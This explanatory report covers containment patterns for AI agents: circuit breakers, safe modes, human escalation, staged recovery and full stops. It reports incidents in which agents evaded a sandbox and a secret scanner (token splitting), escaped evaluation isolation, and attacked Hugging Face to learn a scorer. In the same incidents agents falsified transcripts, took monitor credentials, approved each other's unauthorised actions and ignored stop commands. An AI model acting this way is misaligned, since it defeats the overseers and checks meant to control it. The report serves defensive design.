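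Forty reviewers aren't really enough, because escalations arrive irregularly and the queue would keep growing. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives an average wait of about three minutes with 41 reviewers and 16 seconds with 45. The formula assumes that escalations arrive independently.

If the bank's system fails and all 200 agents escalate at once, they create 800 minutes of extra work. Forty of the 45 reviewers are busy with the usual requests, so the other five need 160 minutes to clear the backlog. The harness should combine requests that have the same cause, so that one person makes one decision about the bank instead of reviewers handling 200 payments separately.

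When reviewers are scarce, it makes sense to raise the threshold for escalation and review the requests with the highest q·p·L per minute first. Asking reviewers to work faster is a worse solution if they then catch fewer errors. Requests that no one reviews still need a default.

### When nobody answers

If no one answers, an agent can wait, drop the task, continue in safe mode or proceed anyway. The right default depends mainly on what happens if the agent does nothing.

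| Default | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Payments, deletions and changes to bank details | Other work stalls, or the request goes out of date |
| Drop the task | Requests that soon lose their value, such as an order at a price that expires tonight | Nobody notices that the agent never did it |
| Continue in safe mode | Jobs with plenty of safe work that doesn't depend on the answer | Unanswered decisions pile up |
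| Proceed | Reversible, limited actions where delay does more harm | Silence becomes permission |

The invoice agent's best default is usually to hold the disputed payment and continue everything else in safe mode. If an approval arrives late, the harness should check that the invoice and the account haven't changed in the meantime. When the agent drops a task, it should tell whoever requested it.

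Proceeding when no one answers is dangerous as a general default, because a fraudster could send an invoice on a Friday evening and wait for the deadline to pass. Sharma and Shah hold that a missing response from the permission system never counts as permission, and this is a sensible starting point when a person fails to respond too.

The overheating vehicle is an exception, because waiting could destroy the battery. If the battery can last only three minutes and the person on duty usually takes ten to respond, the agent's default action when no one answers is effectively the decision, and the operator should design and test it as one. Someone should still receive the alert.

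The same reasoning works for a late payment only if the agent uses the chance of error for that payment rather than the average for all payments. A payment the agent has escalated is likely to be riskier than average. Suppose the $5,000 invoice has a late fee of $25 a day. At the average error rate of 2%, paying without a review has an expected loss of $100, so after four days waiting costs more than paying. But if the supplier's account has just changed and the chance of fraud is 20%, the expected loss is $1,000, and the fees would take 40 days to reach it. The operator should use that time to find another reviewer.

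### Contain first, decide second

Critics of human review argue that people can't keep up with agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep pace with the code agents write. Senior Executive cites an extreme case from an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take a person more than 190 hours.

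A person doesn't have to act as fast as the agent if software has already stopped the harm. The harness blocks the doubtful action immediately and lets safe work continue while the person decides what to do next.

In rough outline, Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to check each tool call and block the ones it flags as dangerous. After a block, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. In the company's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

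The classifier still missed 11%, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In a tougher test with synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Hossain and colleagues also tested automatic blocking with their monitor, which blocks an action if it finds a violation or lacks enough evidence to decide. For one agent, this reduced the share of unsafe actions that went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

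Containment gives the reviewer more time, but it doesn't reduce the number of decisions. If the 200 agents escalate 600 times an hour, they still need 40 reviewers, and as blocked payments pile up, someone will be tempted to approve them all at once. Containment also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In Yan's experiment, the model stopped all seven unrequested actions and sent them to people, who approved nearly half.

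## How do the three patterns work together, and how does an agent return to normal?

An operator can combine the three patterns into a ladder of states, each more restrictive than the one above it. Circuit breakers and other monitors trigger the moves down, a safe-mode profile defines the restricted state, and people decide when the agent moves back up.

### Five states

For the invoice agent, the ladder might look like this.

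| State | What the agent can do | What triggers it | Who or what can order it | What the agent may finish first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Use all its tools within the usual limits | An approved start or return | The operator | – |
| Closer monitoring | The same, with more checks on its actions | Unusual behaviour, or an open breaker on a tool it needs for checks | The harness or any employee | Everything |
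| Restricted tools | Use only the tools in the chosen profile | An attempt to get round a refusal, or unexplained payments | The harness or any employee | The current step, if the profile allows it |
| Suspended | Nothing, but the harness saves its state | Further attempts while restricted, or no safe profile for the fault | The harness or the manager on duty | Nothing |
| Shut down | Nothing, and the operator revokes its credentials | An attacker controls it, or it keeps acting while suspended | The harness or the manager on duty | Nothing |

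A breaker on one tool can open in any state without moving the agent down the ladder. An agent can also skip states, because monitoring alone does little good when an attacker controls the agent.

The last column is the hardest to fill in. If the agent has marked an invoice as paid but hasn't yet released the payment, an immediate stop leaves the supplier unpaid without anyone noticing. The half-finished step has to be completed or reversed, and once the agent's judgement is in doubt, the harness or a person should do it.

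Reducing an agent's autonomy should be easier than increasing it. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), autonomy can be reduced without authorisation, but a person has to authorise every increase, and the agent never sets its own level. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, likewise propose automatic controls that can only tighten an agent's limits or stop it. If the controls could also loosen the limits, an attacker could exploit them to do so. Their argument is theoretical, and they leave empirical evaluation to later work.

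The drawback is that an attacker or an oversensitive monitor can stop useful work. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing networks of agents, acknowledges that three suspicious-looking interactions over 19 minutes could trigger an emergency stop under its rules. It suggests requiring more anomalies before stopping an agent with a good record, and letting people reclassify a stop as a false alarm so that it doesn't count towards the next one. The prototype doesn't include either remedy yet.

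### MI9's four levels and Ruan's three tiers

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a more detailed system for containing agents. Most of them work at the bank Barclays, and they worry that an abrupt stop can itself do harm. A trading agent that stops halfway through a job might leave the bank without the second trade that was supposed to limit its losses on the first. MI9 therefore has four levels of containment:

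1. **State-preserving monitoring:** the agent keeps working, but the system collects more data and a person checks high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention:** the agent can finish its current task, but it can't make new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction:** the system withdraws some categories of tools and, where possible, substitutes safer versions, such as read-only access.
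4. **Execution isolation:** the agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but fake responses, so people can observe it without any outside effects.

MI9 reserves termination for critical violations that these levels fail to control.

MI9 chooses a level by combining signals from its permission checks, its rules about sequences of actions and its detector of unusual behaviour. It also scores each agent's autonomy, adaptability and continuity between sessions, and responds more strictly to the same violation when the agent's score is higher. In an example for an investment bank, a trading agent gets closer monitoring if it strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy. It loses tools if it accesses a financial instrument without authorisation, and is isolated if its position exceeds 150% of the limit. Wang and colleagues expect each organisation to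 set its own thresholds.

If an agent loses a permission, MI9 may also have to revoke it from any sub-agents, which are agents that the first agent started. Otherwise, the parent agent could use them to bypass the restriction. A violation by a sub-agent can also lead to closer monitoring of its parent. If several agents together break a rule that none of them breaks alone, MI9 can contain them jointly. These measures require an accurate record of which agent delegated what to which.

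Two of the levels carry risks. Planning intervention lets the agent finish its current task, which is a mistake if that task is paying a fraudster. Execution isolation can mislead people if the agent's messages still reach them. For example, the agent might tell a supplier about a payment that happened only in the simulation.

The evaluation provides little evidence about the four levels. It used 1,033 synthetic scenarios and no live agents. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and scored the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools. It blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations before they were complete, though the other systems blocked 11.6% and 2.0%. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the levels with one another or with a simple shutdown. They also didn't measure how much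 useful work continued under containment, or test how an agent returns to normal.

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes three tiers for a narrower problem, an agent that gives in to repeated pressure. In one case Ruan cites, an agent resisted 12 manipulation attempts in a row and then complied. Ruan would track how often each agent refuses such requests and respond as its refusals weaken.

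| Response | MI9 | Ruan's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | State-preserving monitoring | Advisory tier: log an alert and monitor in more detail |
| Prevent new plans | Planning intervention | No equivalent |
| Limit tools | Tool restriction | Restrictive tier: allow fewer tools and require approval for high-impact actions |
| Prevent outside effects | Execution isolation, with fake tool responses | Circuit breaker tier: freeze the agent and send the case for forensic review |

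The advisory tier starts when an agent moves more than one standard deviation from its baseline. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about 16% of a healthy agent's readings will cross that line in the worrying direction, compared with 2.3% at two standard deviations. That rate may be acceptable for log entries, but people would soon ignore alerts that appeared that often.

Ruan proposes these tiers as part of a research agenda, in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Ruan says researchers still need to specify, among other things, the exact conditions for moving between tiers and the procedure for recovery.

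### One bad morning for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent releases a $1,200 payment to a printing company at 9:58, and the bank hasn't confirmed it yet. The next invoice is for $5,000 from Acme Ltd and lists a new account for payment. The operator's rules require the agent to read a supplier's record before changing that supplier's bank details.

| Time | What happens | Agent's state |
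|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | "Read supplier record" times out, and the agent tries again. | Normal |
| 10:02 | After five 30-second timeouts in a row, the breaker opens. The harness also refuses changes to bank details, because the agent can't make the required check. | Closer monitoring |
| 10:04 | The agent finds an email, apparently from Acme, with the new account number. It tries to forward the email to an address from which the supplier database imports changes automatically. The harness blocks it. | Restricted tools |
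| 10:05 | The harness saves a copy of the session and sets Acme's invoice aside. It restarts the agent in "prepare only" mode from a checkpoint made before the agent opened that invoice, and alerts the accounts manager. | Restricted tools |
| 10:09 | The supplier database answers a trial call, and the breaker closes. | Restricted tools |
| 10:20 | The manager calls Acme on the phone number in its existing record and learns that its account hasn't changed. She rejects the change and keeps the agent restricted. | Restricted tools |

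The harness caught the attempt at 10:04 only because the operator had tested the agent's possible routes in advance and listed that address as a way to change bank details. Otherwise the email would have gone through, and the next payment to Acme would have gone to the fraudster.

The outage probably contributed to the agent's behaviour. The agent still had an invoice to pay and could not use its usual method, so it looked for another. It is therefore sensible to monitor an agent more closely whenever a breaker opens on a tool it uses for checks. The harness should also block the actions that depend on those checks, as it did here at 10:02.

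The manager's alert should explain that the agent tried to get round a refusal and that the account number came from an email. It should also mention the unconfirmed $1,200 payment, which is unrelated to Acme but still needs attention. She can find out by phone whether Acme changed its account, but deciding when the agent can have its tools back takes longer.

### Payments in progress and actions to undo

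The restarted agent doesn't know whether the printing company has its money. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, blocks automatic retries of an action whose outcome is unknown until there is enough evidence of what happened. For the $1,200 payment, the harness would check the original payment reference with the bank. If the bank has no record of the payment, the harness can send it again, ideally with the same token so that the bank can recognise a repeat. If the bank shows the payment as pending, the harness should wait.

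Reading a record or saving the same draft is safe to repeat without any of this. Other actions need a compensating action if they turn out to be wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides actions into those the system can compensate for fully, partially or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for any in the last group. For the invoice agent, a change to bank details that no payment has used yet would be in the first group, a released payment in the second and a sent email in the third.

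Compensation gets harder when several agents share the same records, because another agent may act on a wrong entry before anyone corrects it.

A common way to organise compensation is the saga pattern, devised for databases in 1987. It splits a long job into smaller steps, each with its own compensating action, and runs those actions in reverse order if the job fails. But an agent decides its steps as it goes, so a developer can't write the whole recovery procedure in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by logging every tool call outside the model. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it uses the log to undo the completed steps. Developers can name the compensating tool in the original tool's MCP description, such as "cancel flight" for "book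 flight". If they don't, a language model chooses one.

In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it needed to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs. An ordinary agent failed all three, even with recovery instructions in its prompt. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC also failed all three. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but they show that a log alone doesn't make recovery reliable.

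An operator should limit the number of compensating actions during recovery, just as with retries. When Perera and colleagues tested a rival system, SagaLLM, without the usual limits on tokens and planning rounds, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions and used 5 million tokens before it aborted. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original might behave differently.

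RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find a compensating tool for it. That is dangerous for the invoice agent, which has no tool for unsending an email. It would be safer to treat such an action as irreversible until somebody confirms otherwise.

After a behavioural failure, the agent shouldn't choose the compensating actions itself, because a "correction" to a supplier's bank details is just as risky as any other change to them. In *Agent libOS*, each compensating action needs its own authorisation. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before the original action, so the person who approves the action can see whether recovery is possible.

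*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, warns that a restarted agent may repeat an action or reuse a one-time approval. The saved state should therefore include unconfirmed actions, completed actions and approvals, as well as the conversation. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 offered any way to undo changes.

### Readmitting a tool and readmitting an agent

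A failed tool can usually return to service automatically, as the supplier lookup did at 10:09. Bholani would also have the router increase the tool's work gradually over several successful calls, so that a sudden rush doesn't overwhelm it.

An agent that misbehaved needs a diagnosis before it returns to normal, because a successful trial call shows only that it can work. The invoice agent might have followed hidden instructions in the email. Its prompt might have put too much pressure on it to clear every invoice that day, or a recent model update might have changed its behaviour. Restarting the agent doesn't fix any of these causes, and each needs a different fix.

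*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes between temporary and persistent halts. If a measure of the agent's drift falls below its threshold within a set time, the system can recover by itself. If the measure stays above the threshold throughout, the matter goes to an outside authority, and the system can't change its own baseline to clear the halt. That ban is sensible, but duration is a poor guide to how serious misbehaviour is. The invoice agent, for example, tried to bypass a refusal only once, in a few seconds, and could look normal afterwards.

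The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) describes a fuller procedure. Investigators copy the evidence before containment changes it, then find and remove the root cause. They try to reproduce the attack to check that the fix works. Finally, the organisation restores the system in phases, with approval at key stages and closer monitoring than usual.

For the invoice agent, investigators could replay the morning's events in a test environment, with the supplier lookup down and the fraudulent email in place. If, in repeated runs, the agent stops and reports the problem, it could return to paying invoices under $500, with a person approving each payment. Larger payments and changes to bank details would come later. If nobody can find the cause, the cautious choice is to withhold both powers permanently.

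### Why returning should be harder than leaving

If the harness restricts an agent when a measure of its behaviour crosses a threshold, and restores its tools as soon as the measure crosses back, an agent close to the threshold will keep switching between the two states because of chance variation. To avoid this, the harness can use a stricter threshold for restoring the tools, which engineers call hysteresis. A thermostat works this way if it turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. *Eureka* (2026) uses two thresholds for the same reason in a system that switches between ways of organising its agents.

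Suppose a checker reviews an agent's actions in batches of 100, and the harness restricts the agent after five or more flagged actions in a batch. The table shows the chances for each batch if flags occur independently.

| Agent's true rate of flagged actions | Chance of restriction (five or more flags) | Chance of return with the same threshold (four or fewer) | Chance of return with a stricter threshold (one or none) |
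|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 74% |
| 5% | 56% | 44% | 4% |

With a single threshold, the agent with a 5% rate changes state after about half of all batches. With the stricter threshold for returning to normal, it changes state about once every 14 batches and spends most of its time restricted. The agent with a 1% rate is rarely restricted by mistake, and when it is, it returns after one or two batches on average.

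The return threshold can also be too strict. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) advises calibrating hysteresis on both sides, because a correction that comes too late can cause the swings it should prevent. If the invoice agent stays restricted for weeks after a false alarm, the accounts team may start approving its drafts without reading them, or ask someone to switch off the monitor.

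A good record in safe mode is also weak evidence that an agent is ready to return to normal. The calculation assumes that the agent does the same kind of work in both states, but an agent in "prepare only" mode can't make an unauthorised payment however bad its judgement is. The operator has to test the powers it wants to restore, in a replay or in small, supervised trials.

### OpenAI's staged return

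OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a case of staged return. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that can work by itself for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

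In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two pieces to hide it from the scanner and reassembled it later.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model retained instructions less well over long runs, and trained it to retain them better. It also built a monitor that evaluates the whole run instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can then let the model continue if the alarm was false.

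Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that everything they missed was low severity, but it gives no figures. The replays also couldn't reproduce every situation exactly. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command happened to time out before it ran, which may partly explain its low severity rating.

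OpenAI then restored limited internal access under continued monitoring. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version conservative, and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. This is broadly the procedure that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. However, OpenAI assessed its own work and doesn't say how long the pause lasted.

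The user makes the final decision about a paused session and presumably wants the job finished. People often approve risky actions when an agent asks, so an operator copying this design would be wise to send the most serious alerts to someone other than the user.

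## Do the patterns still work when the agent itself is the problem?

Circuit breakers and safe modes come from systems in which the broken part doesn't resist repair. A failed order database doesn't look for another way to receive calls when a breaker cuts it off. An agent set on finishing its task might look for a way around a breaker, even with no wish to survive, because it can treat the block as one more obstacle. OpenAI's long-running model did this when it split an authentication token in two to get it past a scanner.

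### What depends on the agent's cooperation

Each pattern has parts that work only if the agent obeys or reports honestly, and parts that the operator can enforce whatever the agent does.

| Pattern | Depends on the agent | Enforced from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Counting the failures that the agent reports | Counting and blocking calls as they pass through the harness |
| Safe mode | An instruction not to use certain tools | Refused calls, revoked credentials and blocked network connections |
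| Escalation | The agent asks when it is unsure, and describes the request itself | Fixed triggers, such as the amount, and facts from a separate monitor |
| Full stop | A message telling the agent to stop | Ending the process and revoking its access |

America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* describes an agent that began rapidly deleting the email inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. It continued despite her many attempts to stop it, and by her own account she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down. Telling an agent to stop does little if it can still use its tools, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out.

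How well a control in the last column works depends on how separate it is from the agent. If the invoice agent can run commands on the computer that stores the harness's settings, it may be able to change those settings.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence on uncooperative agents comes from OpenAI's own tests. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got past both limits and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

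The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

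| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began rebuilding it. |
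| July 7 | The evaluations resumed. |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluations and connect them to the attack. |

On July 5, OpenAI closed the route it knew about and restarted, much like a breaker that trips and then resets. The agents found another route within about a day. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that reset quickly for accidents, such as a runaway interaction between agents. If an AI system is working against its operators, Gruetzemacher recommends keeping restrictions in place until someone has verified that it is safe to lift them.

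The July agents don't fit neatly into either group. They had no plan to undermine human control in general, but they responded to each block as an intruder would. So for an operator choosing between a quick reset and a lasting restriction, it seems more useful to ask whether the agent adapts to blocks than whether it means harm.

The alert on June 27 worked, but the people who received it let the evaluation continue. On July 5, the leaders of the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

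OpenAI has since changed the default so that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But OpenAI's target for sending notifications is also 30 minutes, so an agent could have an hour before staff pause it. On July 11, agents were sharing working credentials on the message board 26 minutes after they first exposed Hugging Face's internal data. The deadline is therefore safe only if software blocks the activity while staff decide.

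OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic is focusing more on testing whether AI monitors can detect sabotage.

The incident provides little evidence of how OpenAI's usual safeguards would have performed, because OpenAI ran these tests without them. It also wasn't running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI claims that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI already understood the incident when it improved the monitoring and tested it on that incident.

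### When no single agent crosses the line

METR found that the agents in the July incident together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked their own tasks by running experiments to learn something for the others.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly 58 per agent. Activity was uneven, but an agent with average activity could easily stay under an individual limit. Stopping the busiest agent might not have been enough either. One coordinator sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. But that coordinator had taken over from an earlier agent, so another might have replaced it.

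Operators need some limits that apply to the whole group of agents, such as the total going to one account or the number of agents writing to one shared file. Suppose a company runs 40 invoice agents, each with a limit of $500 per payment, and a fraudster persuades all of them to pay $450 to the same new account. The company loses $18,000 without any agent exceeding its limit. A breaker that adds up payments by destination could stop the third payment.

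These limits catch only the behaviour the operator thought to count, so removing the agents' means of coordination is also worthwhile. Agents with separate jobs can have their own copies of services and no common place to leave files. If they still find a way to cooperate, the operator needs a single command that stops all the agents on a task, or all those that use a particular model. OpenAI is building a tool of this kind. Stopping so many agents on a false alarm would interrupt far more work, but the operator could save each agent's state and resume quickly.

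Agents can also undermine an escalation protocol by approving each other's actions. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. The harness should accept approvals only through a channel that no agent can write to, and check who sent them. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help, but this safeguard still depends on the agent's judgement.

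Some agents used good judgement. A few saw what the others were doing and refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also asked one another to pause, but at least one group complained on the board that others had ignored its requests. This kind of cooperation reduces harm but does not contain it.

### What a stop leaves running

Ending an agent's process stops it from making new decisions, but the effects of earlier ones can continue. In *AI Agent Kill Switches*, written for a company that sells agent controls, Kelly points out that a kill switch doesn't disable an agent's credentials, tools or sub-agents.

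OpenAI's clean-up shows how much can remain. In the first hours of July 20, responders stopped six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on the main model's family was shut down. However, they found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

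Access that an agent leaves behind can still be dangerous after the agent is gone. On July 19, agents running a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in.

For the invoice agent, a full stop would need several steps:

1. Block outgoing actions at a point the agent can't reach, such as the bank's side of the connection.
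2. Revoke the agent's credentials, along with any it created or copied.
3. Stop its sub-agents, using the harness's record of what it delegated.
4. Cancel queued actions, such as a payment scheduled for Friday, and delete any automatic rules the agent set up.
5. Save the logs and find out what happened to actions already in progress.
6. Search shared files and memory for credentials or instructions that another agent could pick up.

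Blocking comes first because a sub-agent could send a payment while the other steps are under way. The last step is the easiest to skip because nothing seems to be happening by then.

An agent's own statement that it has stopped is weak evidence, so the operator should confirm the stop from outside the agent, for instance by checking that the bank now rejects its credentials.

### Outsiders who trigger the safeguards

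An outsider can exploit a safeguard without controlling the agent. If a breaker counts errors caused by malformed requests, anyone who can send such requests can trip it. With AWS's example settings, a tripped breaker allows a trial call to the tool every 30 seconds. If an attacker's bad request were the trial call each time, the attacker could keep a shared tool out of use with 120 requests an hour.

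The harness can prevent this by using its own health check as the trial call and by not counting errors caused by the request. It should also record who sent the material that caused each alarm. If a fraudster sends invoices full of suspicious instructions to get the agent suspended just before a payment deadline, the harness can set those invoices aside, block the sender and restart the agent from a clean checkpoint. The accounts team still needs a way to pay urgent bills by hand, or the fraudster may succeed.

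An attacker may also trigger the fallback deliberately, which is called a downgrade attack. In the POODLE attack, which Google researchers described in 2014, an attacker made a web browser fall back to an old encryption protocol with a known kind of weakness. An attacker could similarly overload the invoice agent's main model to force a switch to a substitute that is easier to fool, or send the reviewers so many requests that they stop reading them.

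The best protection is a rule that no fallback may increase the agent's powers or weaken its checks:

Perm(fallback) ⊆ Perm(normal)

Checks(fallback) ⊇ Checks(normal)

If a check can't run, the harness should block every action that depends on it. If changes to bank details are checked against the supplier database, an attacker who takes the database down can delay a change but can't get one through unchecked. The harness should also alert someone when an unexplained fallback comes shortly before an unusual request.

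### When the monitor or breaker fails

The agents in the July incident obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool on July 19, along with hundreds of other secrets. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. That figure is rough because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, which it says were often unreliable. OpenAI says the falsification attempts it observed didn't affect the logs its graders and monitors see.

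If the monitor stops working, the harness can either block all the agent's actions or let it continue unmonitored. Gruetzemacher argues that a compromised breaker should disconnect the system by default. This makes particular sense for an uncooperative agent, which could otherwise escape control by disabling the breaker. One way to do this is to make the agent's permissions expire every few minutes unless the monitor renews them. If the monitor crashes, the agent then loses its permissions even if nobody notices the crash.

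The argument for keeping the agent running is that people may depend on the service. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services built on it. If an agent sorts emergency calls, people could die if it is disconnected without a replacement. Gruetzemacher also recognises this risk, and considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power grids, because a false alarm would do so much damage.

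A simple comparison helps with less extreme cases. Let h be the chance per hour of a harmful action that the monitor would have stopped, L the loss from it, and D the hourly cost of blocking the agent. Blocking is cheaper when

h·L > D.

Suppose the invoice agent has a 0.1% chance per hour of making a harmful payment that would lose $50,000, and blocking the agent costs $200 an hour at the end of the quarter. The expected loss is $50 an hour, so letting the agent run is cheaper. But if the monitor fails without explanation, someone may have disabled it deliberately, and the average rate no longer applies. At a 5% chance per hour, the expected loss is $2,500 an hour, and the operator should block the agent.

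The operator can often avoid the choice. The invoice agent can keep preparing payments without a monitor if the bank rejects any payment it submits. Emergency calls can go straight to human dispatchers if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the job. Disconnection is a reasonable default only when somebody has prepared for the consequences.

Several monitors can also make a failure less likely to matter. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If the harness blocks an action when at least two out of three flag it, and their errors are independent, the chance of a miss falls to

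3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%,

and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.03%. Three copies of the same model would do much worse, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. OpenAI likewise concludes that each security goal needs several controls that work independently.

### Reduced modes or full stops?

Supporters of shutdown powers see the July incident as proof that somebody must be able to turn AI systems off. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, calls the incident, and three others that Anthropic found in its own tests, "warning shots". Lieu and fellow congressman Nathaniel Moran have proposed a kill-switch law. According to DW, they want the US Department of Homeland Security to be able to order companies to shut down models they have lost control of. Homeland Security Newswire recommends that organisations deny agents access to their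 systems until a stand-down drill has shown that the agents stop.

A good technical argument for a full stop is that it requires fewer predictions about the agent than a safe mode does, even if it takes several steps to complete. A safe mode works only if the operator knows everything the agent can do with its remaining tools. The July agents used weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so a list of permitted tools would have been a poor guide to what they could do.

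In a November 2026 essay quoted in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, the AWS chief executive compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which drivers keep as a last resort while they rely on the main brakes and steering. He wants agents to have no more permissions than the people who operate them, and often far fewer, along with continuous monitoring and stress tests of the controls. According to TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026), he wants this engineering to happen "alongside the policy conversations". AWS sells tools for building and controlling agents, so Garman has a commercial interest in this view.

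In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot recommends stopping an agent by revoking its access and leaving everything else running. Large organisations run thousands of models and agents on shared infrastructure, so turning everything off to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. The executive also claims that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents.

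That claim is convincing for Anthropic's incidents. Claude models reached three outside companies through an internet connection that should have been closed, and nobody can stop an agent they don't know is misbehaving. The claim is less convincing for OpenAI's, because the runs that attacked Hugging Face wouldn't have taken place if the company had stopped the evaluations on June 27 or kept them stopped after July 5. OpenAI already had the power to stop them, though, so a law giving the government the same power would have helped only if officials had understood the warning signs better than OpenAI's staff.

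The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since Garman's car still has an emergency brake. The practical question is when to use it. If a payment service fails, or the harness blocks an agent's first attempt to exceed its limits, a reduced mode makes sense because the controls are still working. But Garman says that if the boundaries leave a gap, AI models will "go through it". Once an agent has got past one control, the operator no longer knows which of the others will hold, so the safer course is to stop the agent completely, along with any others that share its model, task or access, and keep unrelated systems running.

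OpenAI eventually did something similar. It blocked the evaluation entirely, cut off its research workloads' outbound network access, and later stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It has since let workloads resume one at a time, with tighter limits and more monitoring. Its customers' services kept running throughout because they didn't depend on the research systems it had to shut down.

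## What do current laws, official guidance and vendor frameworks ask for?

When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, the company itself decided when to stop and restart the evaluations. As of December 2026, most official documents on AI agents still leave those decisions to the operator. They recommend limiting what agents can access, asking a person before serious actions and having a way to stop an agent, but almost all of these measures are voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

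### The six agencies' joint guidance

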